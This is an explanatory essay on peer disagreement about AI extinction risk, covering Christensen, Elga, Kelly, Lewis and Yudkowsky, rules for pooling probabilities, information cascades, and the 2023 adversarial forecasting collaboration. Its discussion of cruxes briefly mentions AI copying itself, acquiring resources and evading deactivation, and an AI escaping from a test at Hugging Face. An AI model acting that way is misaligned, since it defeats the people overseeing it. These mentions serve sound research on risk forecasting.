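Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, describes a disagreement over a restaurant bill. Five friends agree to add a 20% tip and split the total evenly. One of them does the sum in her head and gets $43 each, while another gets $45. The two have done this many times and usually agree, and when they don't, each has been right about half the time. Neither is tired or drunk, and neither feels more confident than usual. Christensen thinks the friend who got $43 should now consider $43 and $45 about equally likely.

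This is the *equal-weight view*, which Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, also defends. The argument for it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Before doing the sum, she had good reason to think that if they disagreed, each would be equally likely to be wrong.
2. When she judges who made the mistake, she must not rely on the reasoning that is in dispute.
3. Nothing else about the occasion favours either of them.
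4. So she should think that they are equally likely to be right, and move about halfway.

Most of the controversy is about the second premise. Without it, she could reason that the answer is $43 and her friend got $45, so her friend must have made a mistake. Christensen compares this to trusting a watch because it is on your own wrist. If two equally good watches read 4:10 and 4:20, each owner knows that one of them is wrong, but not which.

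To defend his view, Elga imagines a person who disagrees with her friend about arithmetic a hundred times. If she could reasonably be 70% confident of being right each time, she should expect to have been right about 70 times, and conclude that she is better at arithmetic than her friend. Elga calls this absurd, because the person would have reached that conclusion without checking a single answer.

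Neither philosopher thinks that peers always deserve equal weight. She could keep her own answer if her friend had announced that each share was $450, more than the entire bill. Christensen explains that she has checked her answer against common sense, a very reliable method, and has no reason to think her friend did the same. Elga's explanation is that before the meal she would have expected her friend to be the one mistaken if the friend gave an answer that struck her as insane. Bogardus, in *A Vindication of the Equal-Weight View*, accepts equal weight but finds both explanations of such cases unsatisfactory.

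Many people on each side of the AI dispute find the other side's figures as absurd as $450. Elga points out that this mutual feeling can restore the symmetry. If two friends have often thought each other's answers insane, and each has been wrong about half the time, neither should trust the feeling.

Being very confident isn't a reason to favour your own answer over an equally reliable person's, either. Christensen imagines a lottery with a million tickets, in which the three numbers printed on each ticket add up to its entry number. You add up the numbers on a friend's ticket and are more than 99.9999% sure that it has lost. Your friend then does the same sum and says it has won. Unless she is joking, your confidence should fall a lot, because you are as likely as she is to have added wrongly.

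### Kelly's total-evidence view and the steadfast view

Kelly, in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* (2010), objects that the equal-weight view makes the original evidence irrelevant. Suppose two peers study the same evidence for a hypothesis. One gives it a 20% probability, which is what the evidence supports, and the other misreads the evidence and gives it 80%. On the equal-weight view, both should move to 50% whatever the evidence was. Kelly thinks the person who read the evidence correctly should move less.

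In another of Kelly's cases, the evidence supports a probability of 30%, but both peers misread it and say 70% and 90%. They compare estimates and settle on 80%. Neither had a good reason for such a high figure before they met, and neither has given the other a good reason since. Kelly finds it hard to believe that the meeting could make 80% reasonable.

Under his alternative, the *total-evidence view*, a person should weigh the original evidence together with how each peer reacted to it. In this report's terms, both first-order and higher-order evidence count, and their relative strength varies from case to case. A mathematician who has found a valid proof has very strong first-order evidence. But if colleague after colleague independently examines the proof and rejects it, Kelly thinks she should become less confident, even though they are all wrong.

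On the *steadfast view*, a person may sometimes keep her opinion unchanged. One version, close to Kelly's 2005 position, allows this for whoever judged the evidence correctly. Christensen replies that people can't tell from their own perspective whether they are that person. He imagines a diner who calculates each share of the bill as $43 while 17 arithmetic experts all get $45. The diner would be grossly irrational to stay fully confident, even if $43 were right. Similarly, a doctor who learns that she has taken a drug that makes 99% of people miscalculate doses must have her prescription checked, even if she is among the 1% it doesn't affect.

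Christensen has also answered the charge that his view discards evidence. The Swarthmore Phoenix's *Philosopher Urges Epistemological Conciliation* (2007) reports him saying that conciliation is only a view about how to handle "one kind of evidence", and that it doesn't guarantee a fully rational result. The pair who settled on 80% would have responded properly to their disagreement but would still be at fault for misreading the evidence. Kelly considers a similar answer and finds it odd. If one peer reads the evidence well, the other reads it badly, and both then move to 50%, only one of them would be reasonable, even though they hold the same opinion on the same total evidence.

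For AI extinction, the two views differ less in practice than this exchange suggests. Kelly accepts that when the first-order evidence is weak, other people's opinions can outweigh it. The arguments about superintelligence are far less conclusive than a mathematical proof, so a reader who follows Kelly should still move a good way towards capable people who have examined them and disagree. She would have reason to move less if she had found a definite mistake in their reasoning.

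### Doubts about the rule itself

The philosopher Brian Weatherson points out that the equal-weight view is itself a philosophical position, and many capable philosophers reject it. Anyone who accepts the view should apparently give their rejection equal weight and become less sure of the view. Christensen agrees. He told the philosophy magazine 3:16 AM that he was significantly less confident in conciliation than he would be if all the excellent epistemologists endorsed it, but that he suspected he was still a bit more confident than the view allows.

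The objection lowers a reader's confidence in the equal-weight view without showing that the view is false, so she can still give it some weight. Suppose she estimates the risk at 20% and her peer estimates it at 2%. The equal-weight view would move her to the midpoint, 11%. If she gives that view a 50% chance of being correct, and would otherwise stay at 20%, a natural compromise is 15.5%, which is half the move the view recommends.

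Another doubt is that peers may disagree without either having made a mistake. Kelly describes two people with the same evidence, one 70% confident and the other slightly less, who each regard the other's figure as perfectly reasonable. He sees no reason for either to budge. He argues that a defender of equal weight needs the *uniqueness thesis* to insist that they should. This thesis holds that any body of evidence supports exactly one level of confidence, which Kelly thinks is far too strict. His point seems especially plausible for AI extinction, where no record of past cases fixes the prior odds and two careful people could start from different ones.

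Christensen answers with the example of two doctors who have seen the same records. One gives diagnosis A 65% and diagnosis B 35%, and her colleague reverses the figures. The treatment for A is excruciating. If she sincerely believes that the evidence supports her colleague's figures just as well as her own, she can hardly justify giving the treatment just because the 65% is her figure. She should either conclude that her colleague has weighed the evidence wrongly or move her own figures towards his.

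Christensen adds that even if several opinions can be reasonable, the range has limits, and a very large gap suggests that at least one person is outside it. Two people could put the risk of extinction from AI at 5% and 10% because they had different but reasonable starting points. It is much harder to believe that 0.1% and 99% are both reasonable given the same evidence.

### Whether opponents on AI count as peers

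Nobody can measure how reliable people are about extinction, so a reader can't establish that someone who disagrees with her is her peer. But the two don't have to be exactly equal for the disagreement to matter. Christensen notes that if a friend were slightly worse than you at arithmetic, her disagreement should still lower your confidence in your answer, and if she were slightly better, you should move more than halfway towards her answer. Uncertainty about someone's reliability therefore affects how far to move, but rarely justifies not moving at all.

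Elga offers a stronger reason to discount opponents in his reply to the complaint that equal weight would force everyone to suspend judgment on every controversial subject. He describes two friends, Ann and Beth, at opposite ends of the political spectrum, who disagree about abortion. They have also argued about whether humans have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from some terminally ill infants, and what part rights play in ethics. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these. So even setting aside her own reasoning about abortion, Ann doesn't think Beth is as likely as she is to be right about it. However clever and well informed Beth is, Ann doesn't count her as a peer on this question, and the equal-weight view doesn't require Ann to meet her halfway.

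The AI dispute looks similar. LeCun and Soares disagree about whether machines will seek to preserve themselves, whether AI will advance gradually and whether people will correct its faults in time. Opinions on such matters also tended to go together in Field's survey. Since Soares thinks LeCun is wrong about so many related questions, he might conclude that LeCun is probably wrong about extinction too.

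That inference is weaker than Ann's. Ann can keep her opinion about souls when she sets aside her reasoning about abortion. But claims about self-preservation and correction are premises of the argument for extinction, so Soares can't set aside his reasoning about extinction and still keep his verdict on LeCun's answers about those two topics. He would be marking LeCun down for the disagreement itself, which is contrary to the second premise of the equal-weight argument.

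Elga considers a similar objection, that Ann should treat the whole cluster of issues as one large disagreement. He replies that if she set aside her opinions on all of them, she would have too few left to form a definite view of Beth's reliability, so the equal-weight view would give no verdict. This reply is also weaker for AI, because the two sides share many views outside the cluster. They mostly agree about how neural networks are trained, what counts as a good experiment and how to score a forecast.

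Fast AI progress has settled some questions related to the dispute, and pessimists can reasonably put less trust in sceptics who were counting on progress to stall. But forecasting records don't justify either camp in dismissing the other as a whole.

Elga says that when a disagreement is less deep, people should give their opponents' views significant weight. On AI, most well-informed opponents therefore seem to be near-peers. A reader who counts only people who already share her views on AI as peers will learn very little from finding that they mostly agree with her.

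### Lewis and Yudkowsky on modesty

The effective altruism community and the *rationalists*, a largely online community that tries to improve human reasoning, have both taken a close interest in AI risk and in this problem. In 2017 a member of each community set out a detailed position.

Gregory Lewis, who works on catastrophic biological risks, argues for an extreme form of conciliation in *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017). He thinks you should give your own conviction no more weight than that of any one of your peers, and less than that of people who know the subject better. Suppose Adam is 80% sure that a tree is an oak and Beatrice, his peer, is 40% sure. An outsider who knows only their figures should say 60%. If Adam and Beatrice disagreed about ten thousand trees, the outsider would make smaller errors by splitting the difference than by favouring either of them. Lewis concludes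 that Adam and Beatrice should split the difference too.

Lewis's answer to Kelly's worry about lost evidence is that Adam's 80% already reflects everything he noticed about the tree. If Adam averages it with Beatrice's figure and then adjusts the result to account for the leaves, he counts the leaves twice.

Lewis recommends finding the people most likely to be experts on a question, believing them if they agree, and having little confidence in any answer if they don't. He challenges people who dismiss a group of experts as biased to explain how they themselves are better.

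The method is hard to apply when it isn't clear who the experts are. Lewis gives the example of someone in the early 1940s wondering whether a vastly more powerful explosive is possible. Experts on explosives would probably have said no, while the physicists building the atomic bomb would have said yes. On AI, a modest reader could defer to machine-learning authors or to the much more worried attendees of the Summit on Existential Security. To choose, she has to decide whose knowledge is relevant and allow for self-selection. Lewis concedes that this begins to look like judging the question for yourself, which modesty was meant to replace. He also concedes that few people share his strong view, but he exempts modesty from its own rule, an exception he admits is inelegant.

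Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the earliest people to warn of extinction from AI, rejects any such general rule. His book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) is about when people can justifiably act as if they know better than leading experts, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *Review of "Inadequate Equilibria," by Eliezer Yudkowsky*.

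Yudkowsky's answer depends on incentives. Anyone who spots a mistake in a share price can make money by correcting it, so an amateur should assume she can't beat the market. Other institutions don't reward people for correcting mistakes. One of the book's main examples is the Bank of Japan, which Yudkowsky thought was creating too little money. Its officials had little to gain personally from a better policy, and an outside economist who saw the error couldn't profit from fixing it. A reader commenting on *Against Shooting Yourself in the Foot* took the lesson to be that we should look, case by case, for reasons society might have missed a good idea. The reader agreed with this lesson but found it fairly obvious.

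Years before the book, Yudkowsky said he felt free not to treat a creationist's beliefs as evidence, even though each of them thought the other was the fool. This example is consistent with Lewis's view, since he would dismiss creationism because biologists overwhelmingly do. The two would disagree if Yudkowsky found an argument for creationism convincing, because Lewis would tell him to assume that the biologists had seen something he hadn't.

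Lewis and Yudkowsky also disagree less than the titles of their works suggest. Lewis accepts that there may be no experts on a question, or that the experts may be badly motivated, and Yudkowsky accepts deference where incentives are good. When Lewis posted his essay on the rationalist forum LessWrong under the name Thrasymachus, one commenter worried that people would think his strong version of deference was all that Yudkowsky was attacking.

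Yudkowsky's test gives a reader little reason to defer to anyone on AI extinction. Nobody who bets on extinction could collect the winnings. No university or company promotes people for estimating the risk accurately, and safety organisations depend on donors who already think it is high. These are good reasons to doubt that the typical estimate in machine learning is the best available, but they don't show whether it is too low or too high, and they apply to Yudkowsky's own circle as well. Lewis's challenge also still applies, since someone who rejects the experts needs evidence that her own judgment is better, and hardly anyone has such evidence on this question.

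### Pooling 20% and 0.12%

A reader who gives two opinions equal weight still has to choose a rule for *pooling* them, which means combining their probabilities into one. Different rules can give very different answers. Two groups of forecasters, one worried about AI and the other sceptical, studied the question together and ended with median probabilities of 20% and 0.12%. The simple average is about 10.1%.

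Another common rule takes the *geometric mean* of the odds, which is the square root of their product. The worried group's odds are 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25, and the sceptics' are 0.0012 ÷ 0.9988, or about 0.0012. Their product is about 0.0003, and its square root is 0.0173, which corresponds to a probability of about 1.7%. This is about a sixth of the result from the previous rule, although both rules give the groups equal weight.

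The rules respond to different things, as the results show when one group changes its figure.

| Worried group | Sceptics | Simple average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.12% | 10.1% | 1.7% |
| 40% | 0.12% | 20.1% | 2.8% |
| 20% | 0.00012% | 10.0% | 0.05% |

The simple average suits a reader who thinks that one group has the right picture of the world and that each group is equally likely to be the one. She has a 50% chance of facing a 20% risk and a 50% chance of facing a 0.12% risk, which makes 10.1% overall. The average would barely change if the sceptics' estimate fell from one in a thousand to one in a million, because nearly all the risk comes from the possibility that they are wrong.

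The geometric mean suits a reader who thinks that both groups are judging the same evidence, with errors that tend to multiply or divide the odds. Odds that are ten times too high are then as far off as odds that are ten times too low. Very small estimates have a large effect under this rule, and a single estimate of exactly zero, such as Huang's, makes the result zero whatever everybody else thinks. The rule is therefore risky to use on people who struggle to express small probabilities. The college graduates whose estimates fell sharply when the question's format changed would have had a large effect on the result.

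Each rule also has a mathematical advantage that the other lacks. The geometric mean gives the same result whether a reader combines the two groups' forecasts before or after updating them on the same evidence. Suppose both groups learn of an incident that triples the odds of catastrophe. The geometric mean is 4.9% in either order, while the simple average gives 21.6% if the groups update first and 25.1% if the reader averages first.

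The simple average does better when a risk has several parts. Suppose the worried group's 20% consists of 19% for loss of control and 1% for deliberate misuse, while the sceptics' 0.12% consists of 0.02% and 0.10% for the same two risks. Averaging each part and adding the results gives 10.1%, the same as averaging the totals. The geometric means of the parts add up to only 1.0%, compared with 1.7% for the totals.

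So neither rule is neutral. The geometric mean gives the same result as a weighted average in which the worried group gets only 8% of the weight, while the simple average makes the sceptics' exact figure almost irrelevant. The disagreement between these two groups seems to come more from different pictures of the future than from random error, which favours the simple average. Getting 10.1%, though, requires treating the two pictures as equally likely to be right. A reader who gave the worried group a one-in-four chance of being right would arrive at 5.1%.

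Neither rule can produce a figure outside the range of opinions it combines, but the right answer is sometimes outside that range. If two people start at 50% and separate evidence moves each of them to 80%, each set of evidence has a likelihood ratio of 4. Someone who has both sets should multiply the ratios, which gives odds of 16 to 1, or 94%. People who have read the same arguments about AI don't have separate evidence, so their agreement doesn't justify moving that far.

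### Juries and cascades

The *jury theorem*, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785, is the mathematical case for treating each person who shares an opinion as further evidence for it. Suppose the members of a jury vote on a yes-or-no question, each has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and their votes are independent. As the jury grows, the probability that its majority is right rises towards 100%. If each juror is right 60% of the time, a majority of three is right 65% of the time and a majority of 101 is right 98% of the time.

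Elga applies this reasoning to someone who disagrees with 99 peers. If the 99 really did assess the question independently, he thinks she should let their views outweigh hers, even though it may seem wrong for her own careful thought to count for only a hundredth of the total.

The theorem also implies that larger juries do worse when each juror is more likely to be wrong than right. If each juror is right only 40% of the time, the majority of a 101-person jury is right about 2% of the time. Nobody knows whether the typical AI researcher has a better-than-even chance of being right about extinction, so even a large majority of researchers who judged independently would be hard to interpret.

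People's opinions are also rarely independent. Kelly quotes the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who noticed that Oxford-trained philosophers of his generation nearly all accepted a distinction between truths of meaning and truths of fact, while those trained at Harvard mostly rejected it. Cohen couldn't believe this was an accident. Kelly thinks students who take a belief from their teacher add no further evidence, like the followers of Goldman's guru. Even if two people have never influenced each other, their agreement counts only once if they would react to any evidence in the same way.

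An *information cascade* can make a crowd's agreement weak evidence even when everyone in it is rational. Imagine that 100 researchers say in turn, in public, whether they think AI is a serious danger. Each has a private clue that points to the right answer two-thirds of the time. The first two follow their own clues. If both say yes, the third should say yes even if his own clue points to no, because two clues outweigh one. The fourth knows that the third would have said yes regardless, so she learns nothing from his answer and should also say yes. Everyone after her says yes for the same reason, so the 100 statements reflect only two clues.

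When the first two researchers agree, they are both wrong one time in five. If all 100 had written down their clues before hearing anyone else, a majority would have been wrong less than one time in a thousand. Opinions about AI often spread publicly, one after another, on social networks and in open letters, so a cascade can start on either side.

Partial deference does similar damage. A commenter on Lewis's essay described a simulation in which people guess a cow's weight one after another, each blending a private observation with the average of the guesses so far. The more they deferred, the more slowly the crowd approached the true weight. If everyone after the first person bases their guess 90% on the average of earlier guesses, the average of 100 guesses still has a typical error about two-thirds as large as that of one person guessing alone. With no deference, it would be a tenth as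 large as one person's.

Lewis recommends that people keep two figures, one for how the evidence looks to them and another that also accounts for other people's views. Lewis advises acting on the second but usually publishing the first. A reader who averages experts' adjusted figures will count some opinions several times. Hinton gave a similar pair of figures, his own impression of the risk and a lower one that allowed for other people's views.

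### The effective number of opinions

A formula from statistics shows how much a crowd loses when its members tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose n people give estimates that are equally reliable, and r is the average correlation between their errors, from 0 if the errors are unrelated to 1 if they are identical. The average of their estimates is then only as accurate as the average of a smaller number of independent estimates:

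effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

The formula comes from comparing variances. If one person's estimate has variance v, the average of n independent estimates has variance v ÷ n. A correlation of r between the estimates multiplies that variance by 1 + (n − 1) × r, so the crowd's average is only as precise as that of an independent crowd smaller by the same factor.

If the errors of 100 signatories of the 2023 Statement on AI Risk have an average correlation of 0.1, their opinions are worth about 9 independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, they are worth about 2. Adding more people barely helps, because the equivalent number of independent opinions can never exceed 1 divided by the average correlation. At a correlation of 0.5, a thousand signatories would still be worth about 2.

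The same discount applies to a hundred sceptical machine-learning researchers. Nobody knows how correlated the errors are within either group, since measuring that directly would require knowing the right answers about extinction, but the correlation is unlikely to be close to zero. In the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress on the same benchmarks, which is consistent with correlated errors.

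The formula also gives a better answer to the worry about counting for only a hundredth. Suppose a reader's own estimate is 2%, 100 other people average 20%, and she takes a simple weighted average. If everyone's errors are independent, she should give herself one part in 101 and end at 19.8%. If the others' errors have a correlation of 0.5 with one another but none with hers, the others count as about two people, so she gets a third of the weight and ends at 14%. But if she learned about AI from the same books and friends as they did, her errors will be correlated with theirs too. She should then count herself as just another member of the crowd and move almost all the way to 20%, though that figure is hardly more reliable than the average of two independent guesses.

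## Whether an argument's failure to persuade counts against it

A reader who averages other people's estimates, even after discounting for shared errors, is treating their conclusions as evidence. If she has followed the arguments herself, she might think she can set those conclusions aside. Yudkowsky (2007) similarly argued in *Argument Screens Off Authority* that someone who fully knows an argument has very little left to learn from the status of the person who made it. If so, an argument's *reception* (who accepted, rejected or ignored it) should matter little too, and pessimists need not worry that many capable people have heard their case and remained unconvinced.

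### Argument and authority

Yudkowsky imagines a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent who each make a surprising claim about rocks. A listener who hears only the claims should trust the geologist far more. But if both then give full technical arguments that are equally good, and the references check out, the geologist has a minor advantage at best.

His explanation uses a chain of causes. A sprinkler runs for 10% of the night, and while it is on there is a 90% chance that the pavement is slippery. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery pavement at 9%. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is on should say 90%, and learning that it is also night shouldn't change her answer. Knowledge of the sprinkler *screens off* knowledge of the night. Similarly, if a claim is true there tend to be good arguments for it, and those arguments lead experts to believe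 it. A reader who has the arguments learns nothing more from the experts' belief:

P(claim is true, given the argument and the experts' belief) = P(claim is true, given the argument)

This is a claim of *conditional independence*, and it follows from the chain. But a reader observes only how strong an argument seems to her, and she can be wrong. Another person's verdict is a second measurement of the argument's strength, so it still carries information.

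Suppose a reader initially thinks an argument is as likely to be sound as unsound. She finds 80% of sound arguments convincing, but also 30% of unsound ones. If this one convinces her, her odds that it is sound rise from 1:1 to 8:3, a probability of 73%. An equally able friend then reads it independently and isn't convinced. That would happen 20% of the time with a sound argument and 70% with an unsound one, so her odds fall to 16:21, a probability of 43%. She could ignore the friend's verdict only if she never misjudged arguments herself.

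Yudkowsky himself concedes that good authorities are more likely to know of counterevidence an argument leaves out, and that judging a step may take intuitions that come only with thirty years of experience. He would give slightly more weight to a statement about probability theory from the physicist E. T. Jaynes than to the same statement from himself. But he thinks a better argument easily outweighs that advantage, and mentions that he has found a small error in one of Jaynes's books.

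The economist Robin Hanson objected that people rarely present a full technical case to an audience able to follow it, and often present only a small fraction of what convinced them. Yudkowsky agreed, but replied that people usually trust authority too much when they can partly evaluate an argument. Seventeen years later another commenter thought much of the public trusted it too little. A single flaw can ruin an argument, a partial check may miss it, and popular cranks are often better debaters than experts. Yudkowsky also wrote that his advice fails for global warming, because so many observations bear on it that a person who tries to check them all will do even worse than one who tries to choose an authority.

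The standard argument for AI extinction risk is short enough for readers to learn every step. The steps are much harder to judge, because readers have never been able to test their judgment of what superintelligent systems would want or how people would respond to them. Other people's verdicts should therefore count for more here than in algebra, where readers can check each line.

### Eleven unmoved sceptics

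Suppose that eleven careful sceptics study an argument and none of them moves towards its conclusion. Suppose also that a sound argument would move 60% of such people and an unsound one 20%. Each sceptic then has a 40% chance of staying put if the argument is sound and an 80% chance if it is unsound, which is a likelihood ratio of 1 to 2. If the eleven judged independently, the ratios multiply:

(0.4 ÷ 0.8)¹¹ = 1/2,048

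If they think so much alike that they amount to one opinion, the ratio is only 1 to 2.

The table applies this to a reader who was 80% confident that the argument was sound. She puts the risk of extinction at 30% if the argument is sound and 1% if it isn't, since AI might cause extinction in some other way. The middle case uses the effective number of opinions as a rough guide, counting eleven people as about 1.8 at a correlation of 0.5.

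| How the eleven sceptics judged | Likelihood ratio | Her confidence that the argument is sound | Her estimate of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| (before she hears of them) | | 80% | 24% |
| As one opinion | 1 to 2 | 67% | 20% |
| With a correlation of 0.5 | 1 to 3.6 | 53% | 16% |
| Independently | 1 to 2,048 | 0.2% | 1.1% |

The same eleven refusals could therefore be a minor consideration or almost conclusive. Their weight depends just as much on the 60% and 20% figures, which we can't get from intuitive judgments.

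Many sceptics about AI risk say openly that they distrust any long chain of reasoning about the future that can't be tested along the way. Such people may remain unpersuaded however good the argument is. If a sound argument would persuade 10% of them and an unsound one 5%, each refusal is 90% likely when the argument is sound and 95% likely when it is unsound. Even eleven independent refusals would then favour unsoundness by only about 1.8 to 1. The sceptics' distrust may still be wise, because long arguments about the future have often been wrong. But a reader can account for that record in her prior odds, and once she has, eleven people applying the same rule of thumb add very little evidence.

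Some evidence on how often people change their minds comes from *adversarial collaborations*, in which researchers who disagree plan a joint investigation that both sides accept as fair. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports scholars' answers when asked whether such a project had shifted their own or their adversary's beliefs. About 34% described some updating, 24% described none, and 41% gave answers that the researchers classed as complicated. If half of all arguments are sound, and sound arguments persuade 60% of people while unsound ones persuade 20%, then 40% of people would change their minds overall, which is not far from 34%.

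The 60% is probably too high for a fair comparison, though. The survey question covered a shift by either party, so the rate for each person should be lower. Some of the scholars also credited new studies with showing when each side's intuition held, and nobody can run a study to test whether superintelligence would kill everyone.

### The adversarial collaboration of 2023

The Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration on AI risk in April and May 2023. It produced the medians of 20% and 0.12% that gave such different results under different pooling rules. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the collaboration in detail, and *Risk Analysis* published a version in December 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

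The institute recruited eleven sceptics from its 2022 tournament, nine of them superforecasters and two domain experts. All had put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% and had written good explanations of their forecasts. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject. The institute found them through staff at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that paid for the project, and the wider effective altruism community. It expected each of them to put the probability above 10%.

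Over eight weeks, the sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project and the concerned group spent 31. The sceptics read a series of essays on AI by Holden Karnofsky and questioned specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. The two groups debated in an online forum, and every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. On these calls they summarised each other's views and looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change someone's view of the main question.

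The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues defined such a catastrophe more narrowly than usual, as either extinction or a collapse that keeps the human population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. A future in which prosperous humans lived permanently under machine control would not have counted.

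| Group | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

Five sceptics raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and another changed a figure only because of a typing mistake. None ended above 2%, and the group's mean fell slightly while its median rose, so the arguments had no clear effect in either direction.

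Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, though the sceptics' arguments were mostly not the cause. Three cited the response of governments and the public to AI risk, which had grown after OpenAI released GPT-4 that spring. One had reconsidered how often other species died out after humans arrived, one had moved some probability from catastrophe to a takeover by AI, and one gave no reason.

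Rosenberg and colleagues tested four explanations of the disagreement. The simplest was that the groups hadn't engaged with each other properly, as critics had said of the 2022 tournament. The hours participants spent and the summaries they wrote at the end make that unlikely. Sceptics said extinction would need many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for concern is mostly theoretical. The concerned group gave almost the same points when describing the sceptics' view. Sceptics could likewise explain the concerned group's arguments that alignment is difficult and that companies might be careless.

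The match wasn't perfect. A commenter on the results noticed that the sceptics' summary of the concerned group's position left out its first point, that *survival* needs many things to go right, some of them unlikely. Three of the concerned participants were also dissatisfied with the other group, compared with one sceptic. Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence against this explanation moderate, which seems right, since a person can repeat an argument accurately without seeing what makes it convincing. Still, the result counts somewhat against Field's suggestion that the least concerned researchers mainly lack familiarity with the concepts, because these sceptics had spent the equivalent of two working weeks on them.

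### Cruxes and the value of information

Another possible explanation was that the groups expected different things to happen by 2030. If so, some event in the next few years should bring their views closer together. Participants and organisers suggested about 250 such events and turned the best into forecasting questions. Each participant estimated how likely an event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if that event happened.

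Rosenberg and colleagues ranked the questions by their *value of information*, which measures how much a person expects to learn from an answer. They could not use the expected change in the person's probability, because it is always zero. In their example, Alice puts the probability of a catastrophe at 20%. She sees a 35% chance that AI will show by 2030 that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown. If it does, she will raise her probability to 28%, and if it doesn't, she will lower it to 15.7%. Weighted by their chances, the two figures average 20%, as they must if she is consistent.

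What does change is her uncertainty, which is greatest at 50% and vanishes at 0% and 100%. The standard measure for a probability p is:

uncertainty = −p log p − (1 − p) log (1 − p)

value of information = uncertainty now − average uncertainty after the answer

Alice's uncertainty, calculated with base-10 logarithms, is now 0.2173. It will rise to 0.2575 if AI shows the ability and fall to 0.1888 if it doesn't, so she expects it to average 0.2128. The value of information is the difference between 0.2173 and 0.2128, which is 0.0045. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would remove all 0.2173, so the question is about 2% as informative to her as that. This was typical of the questions the concerned group ranked highly.

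Some popular topics had no value for the median member of either group, including whether American economic growth would average 4% a year and whether the government would require AI testing. Forecasts about AI solving new mathematical problems also had no value for the median sceptic and little for the median concerned participant. AI has since solved open problems, but by the groups' own account this should have done little to narrow their disagreement.

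The best question for reducing disagreement was whether METR or a similar evaluator would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation "in the wild". Rosenberg and colleagues measured each question's *value of discrimination*, the amount by which two people expect its answer to shrink their disagreement. They illustrate it with a sceptic they call Blake and a concerned participant they call Yael.

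| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If an evaluator reaches that conclusion | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If none does | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Blake put the probability of a positive finding at 15%, and Yael put it at 31.5%. The geometric mean of their odds corresponds to a probability of 22%, which makes the expected gap between them about 21.7 points, one point less than now. On the study's logarithmic scale, the reduction is 5.35%. A positive finding would widen the gap, so all of the expected reduction comes from the more likely case, in which evaluators find nothing and Yael becomes slightly less concerned.

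The median sceptic would react to a positive finding much more strongly than Blake, going from 0.1% to 1%, but gave it only a 1% chance. (The break-in at Hugging Face is relevant to this question but doesn't answer it, because escaping from a test is only part of what an evaluator would have to establish.)

A 5% reduction sounds small, and Rosenberg and colleagues accept that they may have missed better questions. But consistency also limits how much any question could be expected to narrow the disagreement. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently give herself more than a 10% chance of ever reaching 1%, because a larger chance would already put her estimate above 0.1%. People who disagree this much must each think it unlikely that the evidence will move them to the other's view. Also, nobody forecast what would happen if several surprising events occurred together, which might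 matter far more than any one of them.

For each group, the most informative question about the years to 2030 was whether people like them would change their minds. Sceptics chose the question of whether the median superforecaster from the 2022 tournament would come to put the risk of extinction at 5% or more. If so, the median sceptic would move to 1%. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, including Christiano and Soares, would halve their estimates. If they did, the median concerned participant would drop from 25% to 6%. Seven of the nine sceptics who considered the question about alignment researchers would not change their own estimates in response.

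People who had spent weeks on the arguments still cared what their peers would think in 2030. This needn't contradict the idea that argument screens off authority, because their peers would have seen new evidence by then. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants mostly treated a change of mind as a sign that such evidence had turned up, and Yudkowsky could accept that. The sceptics' indifference to alignment researchers' views is harder to defend. It would be reasonable only if those researchers were about as likely to become less worried whether or not the danger had shrunk, but people who have staked their careers on a danger don't usually halve their estimates of it for no reason.

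### A thousand years and two starting points

The groups' forecasts were much closer for longer time horizons and less extreme outcomes. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically important mental work by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. The groups also gave similar chances that AI would do severe harm within a thousand years, defined as extinction, the loss of half the population, or a fall in average life satisfaction to below 4 out of 10.

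| Severe harm from AI | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At some point in the thousand years | 30% | 40% |

(Each figure is a separate median, so the columns don't have to add up.)

80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlighted this result, saying that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe in the next 1,000 years. "Sceptic" is therefore a misleading name for people who expect serious trouble eventually. But the two groups still disagree about extinction this century. The median concerned participant gave a 12% chance that AI would intentionally cause human extinction by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.02%. Forecasts can converge when the outcome is defined more broadly and the period is longer, even if the forecasters still disagree about the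 original question.

The two groups disagreed partly because they expected AI to advance at different speeds. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Sceptics thought some important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that society might choose not to deploy the most powerful systems. They also saw no strong reason to think dangerous goals were much more likely than other goals.

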